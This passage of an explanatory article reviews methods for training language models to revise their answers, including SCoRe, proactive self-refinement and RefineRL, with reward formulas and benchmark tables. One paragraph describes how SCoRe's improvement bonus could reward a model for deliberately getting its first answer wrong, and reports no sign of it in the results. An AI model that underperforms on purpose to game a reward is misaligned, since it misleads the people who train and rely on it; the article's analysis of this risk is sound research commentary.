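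The details of the feedback made no significant difference. Software that listed every error worked about as well as software that only told GPT-4 to try again. GPT-4 did act on the details, changing 94% of the pairs that the software identified as the first error. But it changed the same share when the researchers deliberately flagged correct pairs. Repeated attempts, combined with a reliable way to recognise success, improved the score. Newer models may check colourings much better than GPT-4 did in 2023.

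### Rewarding improvement between attempts

Training could address both problems by teaching a model to fix more wrong answers and break fewer right ones. An early success was SCoRe, a reinforcement learning method that Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues introduced in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). When they simply rewarded correct second answers, both answers improved but the gap between them did not widen, because the model learned to leave its first answer mostly unchanged.

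SCoRe trains in two stages. It first rewards good second answers while keeping the first answers close to the original model's. It then rewards correct answers on both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ equal 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for the second attempt is

$$r_2 + \alpha(r_2 - r_1).$$

With $\alpha = 2$, for example, fixing a wrong answer scores 3, keeping a right answer scores 1, and changing a right answer to a wrong one scores −2. The table shows Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on competition mathematics problems.

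| Training | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, one attempt | 61.8 | 59.4 |
| SCoRe without the improvement bonus | 60.0 | 62.6 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 |

Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improves self-correction by 15.6 points, but most of that comes from eliminating the 11.2 points the original model lost when it revised its answers. After ordinary training, the model scores 61.8% with its first answer alone. SCoRe's second answer scores 2.6 points higher but requires twice as many calls.

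The bonus may give the model an incentive to get its first answer wrong on purpose. In the example, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3 in total, while two right answers earn 2. The mathematics results show no sign of this, since first answers scored 60.0% with or without the bonus. On the HumanEval programming test, SCoRe raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's second answers from 56.7% to 64.6%, while its first answers slipped from 53.7% to 52.4%, a difference of two problems. The whole gain on HumanEval therefore depended on making a second attempt, but the researchers did not compare SCoRe with ordinary reinforcement learning on that test.

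### Revising before the answer is finished

*A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced proactive self-refinement, which trains a model to revise its reasoning while writing a single response. The model earns rewards for following the format and for accuracy, as scored by another model. It also earns 1 point if its answer is clearly better than the average of several unrefined answers, loses 1 if it is clearly worse, and loses 0.5 if there is little difference.

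Across ten sets of tasks, average scores rose after training from 60.9 to 69.1 for Qwen3-8B and from 55.9 to 61.7 for Qwen2.5-7B. Prompting the untrained models to refine their answers gave 65.0 and 57.5, respectively. The trained model revises within a single response, so it produces no separate first answer to measure.

The experiments also lack a version that rewards only format and accuracy, so they don't show how much the extra reward adds to ordinary reinforcement learning. The published formula for the extra reward uses only the quality of the final answer, so a model could earn it by reasoning better without revising anything. When Han and colleagues instead rewarded every revision, whether or not it helped, Qwen2.5-7B's average fell from 61.7 to 56.2.

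One result is hard to reconcile with the others. Han and colleagues report that, in a sample of 384 questions, the trained model corrected 235 of the 267 that the original model got wrong. If it changed few right answers to wrong ones, that would be a gain of about 60 points, compared with six to eight points on the benchmarks.

### Better first answers from practice at revising

*RefineRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer comparison with ordinary training. The researchers trained models on programming problems together with the models' own earlier solutions and feedback on those solutions. The reward is the square of the share of tests that a program passes before its first failure, so passing the first five of ten tests earns 0.25 and passing the first nine earns 0.81. Unlike SCoRe, the method gives no bonus for improving on the earlier program.

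During testing, the model could make up to 16 attempts and run each program on the problem's public examples, so the feedback was partly external. It kept checking its work even after a program passed, because hidden tests might still reveal errors. The table shows Qwen3-4B-2507's accuracy on two versions of LiveCodeBench.

| Training | Version 5, one attempt | Version 5, with refinement | Version 6, one attempt | Version 6, with refinement |
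|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.65 | 71.29 | 55.21 | 62.07 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 66.95 | 72.90 | 57.96 | 63.79 |
| RefineRL | 70.40 | 75.97 | 61.57 | 67.82 |

RefineRL beat ordinary training with the same reward by three to four points, both with and without refinement. But it did not increase the gain from refinement, which on version 5 fell from 8.6 points before training to 5.6 afterwards. Practice at revising mainly improved the model's first answers, much as it did when researchers trained translation models on revisions.

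The better first answers could also have other causes. RefineRL's training set included about 4,200 extra prompts built from earlier solutions. The trained model also wrote an average of about 17,600 tokens per round instead of 10,300.

After training, the older Qwen3-4B gained seven to eight points from repeated refinement on mathematics problems, where no tests were available. Training hardly changed its first answers. Fu and colleagues didn't report how much refinement helped the model on these problems before training, so the gain may not be due to training.

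Training on revisions can improve a model's first answers even without known solutions. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on pairs of the models' own attempts, using the later attempt to guide the earlier one. Across five mathematics competitions, Qwen3-4B's score on first answers rose from 55.8% to 61.9%, compared with 59.6% for the best method based on majority votes. Ten revisions then raised the score to 69.6%.

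In those tests, the model trained on the same problems it later answered, but not on their solutions. The gains were smaller on new problems. After the model trained on problems from one competition, its first answers to problems from three others improved by an average of 2.4 or 3.1 points, depending on the training competition.
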